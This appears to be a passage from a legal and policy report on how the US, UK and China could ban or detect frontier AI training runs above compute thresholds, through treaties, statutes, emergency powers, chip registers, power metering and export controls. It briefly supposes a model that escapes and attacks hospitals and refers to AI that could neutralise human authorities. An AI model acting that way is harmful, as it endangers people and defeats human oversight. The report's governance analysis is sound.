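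The head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days if inaction posed a security risk, and the council could make the change last. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, were not law that American courts could enforce. A change to the thresholds would probably have no automatic effect in American law either, so the implementing statute should let an American agency adopt each new number by regulation.

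### Later statutes and presidential withdrawal

A treaty and a federal statute have equal rank in American courts, so the later one prevails if they conflict. If the United States ratified a training ban in 2029, Congress could legalise larger runs in 2031. Developers could then carry out those runs under American law, but the United States would be violating the treaty. When a statute is unclear, judges try to interpret it in a way that doesn't conflict with the treaty. In 1988 a federal judge refused to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the United Nations in New York, because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to override the agreement governing the UN's headquarters there.

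The president can probably withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval. President Carter did so to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress without deciding who has the power to withdraw. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Thirty-two members of the House sued, and a judge dismissed their case too. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without its approval. It could put a similar clause in the law on a training treaty, although no court has ruled on one.

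Withdrawing from the treaty would not repeal the implementing statute. If a president withdrew the United States from the Chemical Weapons Convention, possessing a chemical weapon would still be a federal crime. A Congress that wanted the training ban to outlast a hostile president should therefore write the limit into the statute. If Congress worried that the United States would be bound while China trained freely, it could make the ban lapse if either country left the treaty.

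The MIRI draft treaty makes withdrawal difficult. A country would have to cite extraordinary events, give 12 months' notice, and move its large chip clusters abroad or disable them. Even after that, other members could attack its data centres if it pursued superintelligence. In the United States, the president would need authority from Congress to take privately owned chips.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes making exit easier. After five years, the members would have to agree on conditions for relaxing the limit. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave on four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, because a longer wait might let a country outside the agreement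 catch up.

Four months' notice gives the remaining members little time to respond if the United States or China withdraws, since either could start a large run on chips it already has. MIRI's terms address that danger, but a government is less likely to sign an agreement it can leave only by giving up its computing industry. Finke's fixed term would probably attract more senators, but Finke acknowledges that it would also let developers prepare for the end of the limit.

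### Countries where treaties apply directly

In Canada and Australia, courts cannot enforce a treaty against a company until the legislature passes a law to implement it. In the Netherlands and France, once parliament has approved a treaty and the government has ratified and published it, courts can apply any provision that is precise enough, and that provision overrides conflicting statutes. In the Netherlands this includes statutes passed later, so parliament could not legalise large runs by statute while the treaty was in force. In France, the treaty overrides statutes only if the other party also complies with it.

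A Dutch judge could directly apply a treaty provision that forbids every person to train above 10^24 operations. But a promise by governments to ban such training, as in the MIRI draft, would need a statute in The Hague as well as in Washington. Prison sentences would also need a statute, because the draft specifies no penalty. Dutch law matters in practice because ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, is Dutch, and the agreement would restrict the sale of those machines.

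### What governments have said in 2026

The United States currently opposes any such treaty. On September 22, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. The next day, the Security Council met on AI and international security at France's request. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, explained the opposition by saying that nobody can effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand, according to 444's Hungarian report *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026). Scher and colleagues also start from this lack of understanding, but conclude that governments should set a low limit until they understand more.

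China sounds more willing. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). These calls fall well short of accepting a cap on training or American inspectors in Chinese data centres. Chinese officials also have other priorities. A Vietnamese report, Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*, describes an article in which the minister of state security wanted tighter control of AI to protect political stability and to compete militarily with countries such as the United States. A foreign ministry spokesman complained that talk of a Chinese threat makes cooperation harder. He was responding to Western AI executives, including Dario Amodei, who want Washington to restrict chip sales to China.

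The experts and executives who addressed the council mostly asked for less than a ban. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. No speaker appears to have proposed a compute threshold.

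The Security Council could in theory act without a treaty, because its decisions can bind every UN member. In 2004 it ordered all countries to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Any of the five permanent members could veto a similar resolution on training runs, and the United States would do so under its present policy. Even if one passed, American courts would probably require a statute from Congress before enforcing it against a developer.

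Senator Sanders, whose bill would make international agreements part of US policy, wants Trump to negotiate a pause directly with China's president, Xi Jinping. He compared this to the nuclear talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House on September 24, and Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep it under human control. Before the meeting, their governments had talked about notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. These notifications would not limit training, but they resemble the early steps in a plan that Scher and colleagues attach to their draft. In that plan, the two governments first set up secure channels and warn each other of large training runs, and introduce the ban two stages later.

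## How the United Kingdom and China could impose a ban

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons could ban large training runs by an Act of Parliament, and no court could strike the Act down. China's leaders could act faster by telling a few companies to stop, without publishing any rule. The British government opposes the only ban an MP has proposed. China's AI rules mostly concern services offered to the public.

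### A ban by Act of Parliament

Under the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty, Parliament can make or repeal any law, and judges must apply what it enacts. So most of the constitutional objections that American developers would raise could not defeat a British Act.

Parliament can also act quickly. In November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the law on embryo research did not cover cloned embryos. Ministers introduced a bill six days later, and the Human Reproductive Cloning Act became law 19 days after the ruling, with a maximum sentence of 10 years in prison. A training ban would take longer, because more people in Britain have money at stake in AI than had in human cloning. If the unelected House of Lords resisted, the Commons could normally override it after about a year, as it did to ban hunting with dogs in 2004.

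The Act could forbid training above a compute threshold and let a minister set the number by regulation. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve the regulation. Under the negative procedure, it stands unless one House rejects it, usually within 40 days, and the Commons last rejected one in 1979. A minister using the negative procedure could therefore raise or lower the threshold, for example from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, with hardly any debate.

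Courts can quash regulations if the minister exceeded the power in the Act or acted irrationally. Parliament banned fur farming in 2000, and in 2003 the High Court ruled the ministers' compensation scheme for farmers unlawful but left the ban in place. An AI developer would similarly have to challenge the compute threshold the minister set, rather than the Act, for instance by arguing that the minister had no evidence for it.

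### What human rights law could do

The Human Rights Act 1998 requires judges to interpret statutes, as far as possible, consistently with the European Convention on Human Rights. If they can't, a senior court may declare the statute incompatible with the Convention, but the statute stays in force. In December 2004 Britain's highest court made such a declaration about the detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The government kept holding most of them until March 2005, when Parliament replaced the law.

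Developers challenging a ban would rely mainly on the right to peaceful enjoyment of possessions, which also protects companies. A state may control how people use their property if it strikes a fair balance between the owner's interests and the public's. In 2007 the UK's highest court rejected claims that the hunting ban violated this right, although some people had lost their livelihoods. A limit on training would probably survive a similar challenge. An order to destroy existing model weights without compensation would be harder to justify.

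A developer who lost in the British courts could go to the European Court of Human Rights, which can award compensation but cannot repeal a statute. In 2005 that court ruled against Britain's ban on prisoners voting. Parliament never amended the statute, and the case closed in 2018 after minor administrative changes.

### Emergency regulations

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Ministers can use this power only in an emergency, which includes a situation, in the UK or abroad, that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the UK because it may cause deaths or disrupt energy, communications or health services. The emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be "about to occur", and the regulations must be necessary and urgent.

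A model that had escaped and was attacking hospitals would qualify. A training run that might produce such a model in four months is a much weaker case. Ministers could argue that the run is itself a situation that "may cause" loss of life, which fits part of the definition. But the words "about to occur" are hard to apply to an attack that might happen next year or never.

If a court accepted that there was an emergency, the regulations could prohibit training and allow officials to confiscate equipment without compensation, as long as the measures were proportionate. They would lapse seven days after ministers laid them before Parliament unless both Houses approved them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers could then make new ones. A run of 5×10^26 operations would take 145 days on 100,000 H100s, so blocking it for that long would require five sets of regulations. The maximum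 prison term for breaking them is three months, and courts can quash them on human rights grounds. No government appears to have used this power, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Against training, it would be most useful for delaying one dangerous run while Parliament passed an Act.

### Orders under the National Security and Investment Act

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block a deal, or attach conditions to it, if it creates a national security risk by giving someone control of a company or asset. Assets include equipment, software and algorithms. In July 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could let an investor buy a data centre on condition that nobody used it for runs above 10^26 operations. Breaking such an order can lead to five years in prison.

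The Act does not cover a developer who trains a model with its own staff on chips it already owns, because nobody has acquired anything. It is less clear whether the Act covers rented chips. Gaining a right to use equipment counts as gaining control of it, but a cloud customer usually buys a service and has no rights over particular machines. Even if renting counted, ministers would have to find a risk in each deal, so they could not use the Act to set a general compute threshold. A company has 28 days to seek judicial review, which asks a court to check whether the decision was lawful. Judges tend to defer to ministers on national security, and in 2024 the High Court upheld an order that made LetterOne, an investment firm with Russian founders, sell a British broadband company.

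### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Neither law supports a general ban, so supporters of a ban need a new Act. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities. ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

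The draft contains no compute threshold. It requires the home secretary to specify computing capacity as a "precursor resource", but this only leads to monitoring. Designated suppliers would have to record who used their chips, how much they used and, if known, for what purpose.

The criminal clauses come much closer to a training ban. They would make it an offence to do work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, such as hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money or developing weapons with little human direction. Developers who didn't intend this could still be guilty if they were reckless, and the draft presumes that the risk was substantial whenever the work did improve such a skill. Since a new frontier model is usually better at hacking than the last one, developers would risk prosecution for most frontier runs in Britain. Individuals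 could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the court would normally have to order the destruction of the weights and the equipment used.

The home secretary would also have to use the negative procedure to prescribe precautions against improving these skills. A bold home secretary might include a limit of 10^25 operations. Developers would argue that the clause covers how to train a model, with examples such as filtering the data, and that ministers must show their precautions restrict no more than the risk requires. A court could well agree. ControlAI could remove the doubt by adding an express power to cap training compute.

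The draft provides two kinds of order for stopping a single run. A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. It has no maximum length. An emergency direction does not require a breach, lasts up to six months and is renewable. The draft gives the developer no hearing or appeal against either order, so the only way to challenge one is judicial review. By contrast, the American FRONTIER Act would provide a hearing and limit provisional orders to 45 days.

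The offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, but an activity counts if a substantial part of its technical or organisational steps takes place there. If staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters designed and directed a training run on chips in Oklahoma, they might be committing an offence, and Google would have a strong reason to move those staff abroad.

The bill has little chance of passing. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an MP outside the government, and such bills seldom get enough parliamentary time. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave November 13 as the date of its first full debate, but the bill does not appear to have advanced since. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, and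 that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

### The cyber security bill and the government's position

Sobel had proposed a narrower power in May, in an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the amendment would have let ministers turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have had to install a way to shut them down, and could have challenged an order in the High Court. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said that the power would help if someone was developing superintelligence on British soil, so its supporters had training in mind. Members of the House of Lords later proposed similar powers. Mondaq reports that the Cabinet Office rejected them, saying that the country cannot "simply turn AI off" and that people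 could still develop or misuse systems elsewhere.

Ministers then tabled their own AI amendment on October 19. Accounts of it differ. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect developers anywhere in the world and test their models, because a developer could count as a critical supplier to a British energy company, for example. Miller's *Cyber security* describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and says any reporting of near misses would be voluntary. Neither describes a power to halt training. MPs were still debating the bill in late November.

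In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's main argument against going further. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports his view that the most advanced AI development is in the United States, with China some way behind, so no single country's law could stop it. He also feared that if Britain forced developers to accept independent testing, it might lose access to their models.

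Reynolds is right that a British ban would not stop a run in Texas. But his worry about access applies mainly to required testing, which would burden American companies that sell in Britain. A ban limited to training in Britain would not restrict them unless they trained there. Reynolds also overlooks Google DeepMind when he says Britain would have "no one to regulate", although the company is American-owned and could move its work elsewhere.

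Burnham wants an international agreement instead. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI was approaching the point of improving itself without human direction, and he set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. The four "guardrails" he proposed for the G20 concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, and none limits the size of a training run. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the parliamentary committee on human rights called for an AI bill in September and that the government's reply did not commit to one. However, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

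### Who can make which rules in China

China has three main levels of national rules. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, a smaller body that meets about every two months, pass laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations, and ministries issue measures. Each level must conform to the ones above it, and no court can strike down a law.

In China, only a law can create a crime, so the government would need a law to make forbidden training punishable by prison. A ministry may not reduce companies' rights or add to their duties unless it has a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Where no such rule sets the penalty, a ministry's measures can generally impose a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. On paper, a ministry acting alone would therefore have little power to ban a training run that costs hundreds of millions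 of dollars.

The formal route can still be fast when China's leadership wants it to be. On February 24, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress banned the eating of wild land animals, effective the same day. The committee could ban training above a compute threshold in the same way.

### Whether China's AI rules reach training

The central rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other bodies issued in July 2023. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice, the company waits for the regulator's approval before launching a chatbot.

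These measures regulate training only through rules on the data. Developers must use lawful sources, respect copyright and get consent for personal information. Under a supporting standard, they should sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful content. None of these rules depends on the number of operations used in training. The measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company could train a model with 10^27 operations for in-house use without filing anything.

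China's research ethics rules, in force since December 2023, require an ethics review before some kinds of research begin, and a second review by outside experts for projects on a special list. The list includes developing algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and developing highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk. A refusal could stop a project before training. But the list has no compute threshold, and a developer can argue that a general-purpose model is not meant for either purpose.

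A broader law may follow. ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* reports that on November 3, 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That presumably includes training, so the standards could close the gap for in-house models, though they would not necessarily limit the size of a run. Earlier plans for an AI law slipped when the State Council, which had listed a draft for 2023 and 2024, left it out of its 2025 plan.

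### Orders to a few companies

Chinese officials can impose restrictions without a new law. They often summon a company's managers and tell them what to change. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips, although it had published no rule against the chip.

Officials could halt large runs the same way. They would call in perhaps ten developers and tell them not to exceed 10^26 operations. They would also tell the main cloud companies, such as Alibaba, Huawei and the state-owned telecoms operators, not to give anyone 69 million H100-hours, or the equivalent on Chinese chips, to train one model. The companies would probably obey, because they need official approval for new chatbots, data centres and much else. A small developer that was not called in would struggle to find enough chips.

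China has already suppressed one kind of large-scale computing mostly in this way. In May 2021 a State Council committee called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, which also needs racks of specialised chips and a lot of power. Provincial officials closed mines within weeks, and Sichuan told electricity companies to cut off 26 of them by June 20. The ministries did not publish their nationwide notice until September. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of world mining fell from over 40% that spring to zero in July, then recovered to about 22% by September as miners resumed covertly. A frontier run would be harder to hide than a scattered group of mines, because its chips usually have to work closely together.

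A freeze on approvals could attract even less public notice. From July 2021 to April 2022, Chinese regulators approved no new video games, and no published rule announced a ban. Officials could block large training runs the same way if companies first had to apply for permission.

### How the two systems compare

| | British Act | British emergency regulations | Chinese law | Chinese order to companies |
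|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks, or over a year if the Lords resist | Days | Days to years | Hours |
| Clarity | Published text and threshold | Published text | Published, but often broad | Possibly only spoken |
| Duration | Until Parliament repeals it | 30 days at a time | Until the legislature changes it | Until officials change their minds |
| Developer's remedy | Declaration of incompatibility, European Court of Human Rights | A court can quash them | No court challenge to the law itself | Very little |

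Chinese companies can sue officials over a specific decision, such as a fine or a cancelled licence, but not to overturn a rule that applies to everyone. The Supreme People's Court has also told judges not to hear cases about non-binding "administrative guidance". If officials told a developer's managers about the limit in a meeting, the developer would have trouble proving that an order existed. Suing would also antagonise the officials who approve its products. Contracts offer little protection either. In December 2021 a Beijing court held a Bitcoin mining contract void as contrary to the public interest, although the parties had signed it before the crackdown.

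The British developer benefits from knowing what the law forbids and being able to challenge how ministers apply it, more than from keeping the right to train. A published threshold also lets the company plan runs just below the limit. A Chinese developer that has heard only a vague warning might stay well below it, so an unclear order could prevent more training than the government intended.

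## Detecting and stopping prohibited training runs

To enforce a training ban, officials must find runs that developers want to hide, prove how large they are and stop them in time. Suppose the United States has banned runs above 10^26 operations, and a company secretly uses 10,000 H100 chips for a run just over that limit. The run would take a little over nine months. Officials would have a good chance of finding it if the company had to buy or rent the chips for the run, but a much worse chance if the company already ran 100,000 chips for its customers and set a tenth of them aside.

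### Following a hidden run

The first trace of a large training run is the purchase of its chips. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, and Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips this advanced in 2023. A government could require manufacturers to number each chip and register every sale, so that an unknown buyer of 10,000 chips would stand out. But the register would show who owns the chips, not what they compute, so the company with 100,000 chips would appear in it as a large, lawful owner. The register would also have to include chips sold before it existed.

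Electricity use can also help reveal a hidden training run. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, so 10,000 of them draw about 14 megawatts day and night. That is more than 90 times the power used to train BLOOM, a 2022 language model that consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Utilities already meter electricity use, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared site. But an extra 14 megawatts would be hard to notice in a data centre that draws several hundred. A climate simulation can also draw the same power as a training run, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

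If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider will have billing records. Under a proposal by Egan and Heim that Ansari describes, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and give a warning at set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's code or data. A warning at 10% of the 69 million H100-hours needed would come about a month into the run. The customer could avoid it by splitting the run evenly among 11 providers, unless the providers shared their totals with a regulator.

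Software can also help identify training from its pattern of power and network use. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Even at that accuracy, most of its flags would be wrong if training runs were rare. If 100 of 10,000 large jobs were training runs, and the software misclassified 5% of them and 5% of the other jobs, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. An agency could reasonably use these flags to choose whom to question, but would need more evidence before cutting anyone off.

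A company that owns its chips has no cloud provider to report it, so the law would need to make owners of large clusters report how they use them. A dishonest company would lie, but lying to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and the lie may be easier to prove than the size of the run. Officials could also compare the reported work with the number of chips and the electricity bill. If a company reported enough customer traffic for 60,000 chips but paid to power 100,000, it would have to account for the other 40,000.

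Inspectors could visit sites to check for prohibited training runs. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required a warrant for surprise workplace safety inspections when the owner objects, but inspectors can get one without evidence of a crime by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. A regulator of AI training could probably get warrants the same way.

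A company's own staff may be the best source of information about prohibited runs that are hard to detect. Dozens of engineers would normally know about a large training run, and any of them could report it. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. Congress could also reward informants, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions over $1 million. Relying on staff may work less well as AI agents take over more of the engineering, because fewer people would need to know about a run.

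### What the hardware can and cannot do

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 methods of controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. The following methods matter most for a training ban.

| Method | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Show who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Power metering | Reveal large, steady loads | Usable now, for rough detection |
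| Site inspection | Check chips and records in person | Usable now |
| Chip register | Track each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Test whether a chip is where its owner reports | Near-term |
| Counter on the chip | Add up operations and stop at a limit | Needs research |
| Training record that others can replay | Confirm how a developer made a model | Needs research |
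| Licence on the chip that expires | Slow or disable a chip without renewed approval | Needs research |
| Joint approval by cryptographic keys | Prevent a run unless all parties sign | Speculative |

Several dozen servers at known positions can check a chip's location by sending it coded messages and timing its replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and each server. By one estimate, these checks would cost less than $1 million over several years.

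A counter that tracks a chip's operations would be the most useful method for enforcing a ban on runs above 10^26 operations, but no secure version exists. H100s already have such counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its built-in software. One proposed replacement would put some 10,000 tiny security blocks on each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Each block would stop working when its allowance ran out. Another proposal would enclose the chip with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If work started in January 2027, a government could start relying on such counters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

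A regulator can enforce a ban before tamper-proof chips exist. Ansari distinguishes between commercial companies, well-funded criminal or private groups, and hostile states. A national ban mainly has to deal with companies, which would be more likely to alter software than to cut open thousands of chips. To deter them, it may be enough for tampering to cost more than obeying the law, or to leave evidence that an inspector can find. A treaty between the United States and China would need much stronger protection, and Ansari finds that the methods it would need most are the least developed.

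Monitoring can also harm people who obey the law. Sastry and colleagues warn that it could expose commercial secrets and personal data, and recommend excluding small-scale computing. That is fairly easy with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a threshold of 10^24 would cover many more users.

### Proving the count in court

A prosecutor would have to prove that the run exceeded the limit, and outside estimates are too rough for that. The company's records would allow the two calculations that the European Commission accepts, one from the hardware and one from the model's design. For the first, investigators might seize logs showing 90 million H100-hours. For the second, they might seize a model with 500 billion weights and evidence that it was trained on 40 trillion tokens.

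| Method | Calculation | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, at 40% of peak speed | 9×10^7 hours × 1.42×10^18 | 1.3×10^26 |
| Hardware, at 30% of peak speed | 9×10^7 hours × 1.07×10^18 | 9.6×10^25 |
| Model design | 6 × 5×10^11 weights × 4×10^13 tokens | 1.2×10^26 |

The company would argue for 30%, which would make the run legal. The prosecutor would answer with the design estimate, since the weights in a seized file are easy to count. But many models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula must count only those. If this model used half its weights for each token, the estimate would drop to 6×10^25. The prosecutor would then need detailed logs of the chips' actual speed, or an engineer willing to testify.

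Because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, prosecutors would probably take only cases well above the limit. A run of 3×10^26 operations would exceed the limit under any plausible assumption about computing speed, while one of 1.1×10^26 might go unpunished. To impose a civil fine, the government would only have to show that a violation was more likely than not.

Congress could make civil and criminal cases easier to prove by requiring developers to keep training logs and periodic copies of the weights, and by making it an offence to destroy them. Experts could rerun short stretches of training and check whether the results matched. In civil cases, the law could also presume that the chips ran at a set speed, such as 50% of peak, unless the developer's records showed otherwise. Prosecutors could not rely on such a presumption in a criminal trial, because *Sandstrom v. Montana*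 (1979) bars judges from telling jurors to presume part of the crime.

Stopping the run is simpler if the company rents its chips, since the provider can suspend the account within hours. If the company owns them, officials would need a stop order, an injunction or a search warrant. They would also have to secure every copy of the half-trained model. Its 500 billion weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so someone could carry the model abroad and resume training there.

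### Training spread over many sites

A developer could avoid having one conspicuous site by splitting the run across several. Newer training methods make this easier because the chips exchange data far less often. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one of these runs, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

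A hidden training run could be split across 20 sites with 500 chips each. Each site would draw about 0.7 megawatts, little enough to pass for an ordinary company's server room. If the sites were in several countries, no one government could inspect or close them all.

The company would still need 69 million chip-hours, and probably more, because training over slow connections tends to waste some computing. It would also still have to buy or rent 10,000 chips. Distributed training therefore weakens power monitoring and inspections much more than it weakens a chip register or shared customer records. A regulator would need to add up all the computing power a company controls, including through subsidiaries and partners, instead of setting reporting limits for each site.

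Ansari considers it unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier. A model of 10 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens takes about 6×10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of our run. If distributed methods do keep up, large runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Mueller, the most sceptical writer Ansari cites, argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This is too strong for a limit of 10^26 operations today, because the chips needed are specialised and come from a few factories. It would be closer to the truth for a limit a hundred times lower.

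### Limiting data centres instead

Congress could limit the buildings and chips that training needs instead of counting operations. Senator Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide. He introduced it on March 25, six months before his superintelligence bill.

The bill covers buildings and equipment on connected sites under common control if they are used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also covers them if they have a capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or equipment that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. About 14,000 H100s draw 20 megawatts, and they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about seven months. The power and equipment test would also cover a weather-forecasting supercomputer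 that never trained a model.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that required federal officials to approve AI products before release, prevented job losses from AI and shared AI companies' wealth with the public. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and that they had local consent and used union labour. One of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium.

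Only the last requirement has much legal force. A later Congress can repeal any statute, so it could end the moratorium in one sentence without meeting the other conditions. If it met all the other conditions but left out that sentence, construction would remain illegal.

S. 4214 does not limit training. A company with 100,000 H100s installed could still complete about 12 runs of 10^26 operations a year, or two of 5×10^26. It could also move chips from serving customers to training, and better algorithms would let it make stronger models with the same equipment. The bill would begin to constrain companies when they wanted bigger clusters or newer chips, although it leaves open whether replacing a broken chip with a faster one counts as upgrading.

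The bill has the advantage of targeting construction, which is hard to hide. A large data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection, and satellites can photograph it. The secretary of energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. But the bill has no penalty clause, so the government would probably have to seek an injunction against a company that kept building.

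From the day of enactment, the bill's export clause would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running models at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the moratorium. The United States would not yet have such laws, and probably no other country would either, so this would be close to a worldwide embargo. The official summary, *Section by Section*, describes a ban on American advanced AI chips and computing hardware, but the bill's definition includes all semiconductors and products that contain them, as long as they are for one of the forbidden uses.

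The bill would therefore be too weak in its first few years to replace a training ban, and it would also restrict a lot of other computing. It would work better alongside a ban, because inspectors could more easily monitor a fixed set of registered data centres.

### Training outside the United States

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors sued an Australian bank in New York over shares bought in Australia. The Supreme Court held that the American law against securities fraud did not apply, even though some of the alleged deception had happened in Florida. If Congress wrote only that "no person may train" a model with more than 10^26 operations, a court would probably read the ban as covering only training in the United States.

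A ban on training models in the United States may not clearly apply when engineers in California direct chips in Norway. The engineers would argue that the law forbids the computation, which happened abroad. Congress could prevent this dispute by writing the ban to cover anyone who trains a model in the United States or directs a training run from there.

Congress could also apply the ban to Americans everywhere, as it did when it made developing chemical weapons abroad a crime for US nationals. A company could still try to avoid the ban by setting up an Irish subsidiary, which the law normally treats as a separate, foreign company. Congress closed a similar gap in 2012 by applying its Iran sanctions to foreign companies that Americans own or control, and a training ban would need the same clause. Export law is another precedent because it already limits what Americans may do for some foreign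 chip projects. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how officials adjusted those limits so that Americans could keep working for companies based in the United States and close allies.

None of these rules would bind a French company that trains in France with French staff. The American government's main power over such a company is control over the company's supply of chips.

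### Chip exports and the November 2026 rule

Before November 2026, American companies needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to any company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company operated (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the licence requirement covered those companies' foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau*, 2026).

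A government can require a licence for chip exports and still approve some of them. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling certain chips to China with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to American users, and the buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

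Remote use had been the large gap. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or the other listed countries. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

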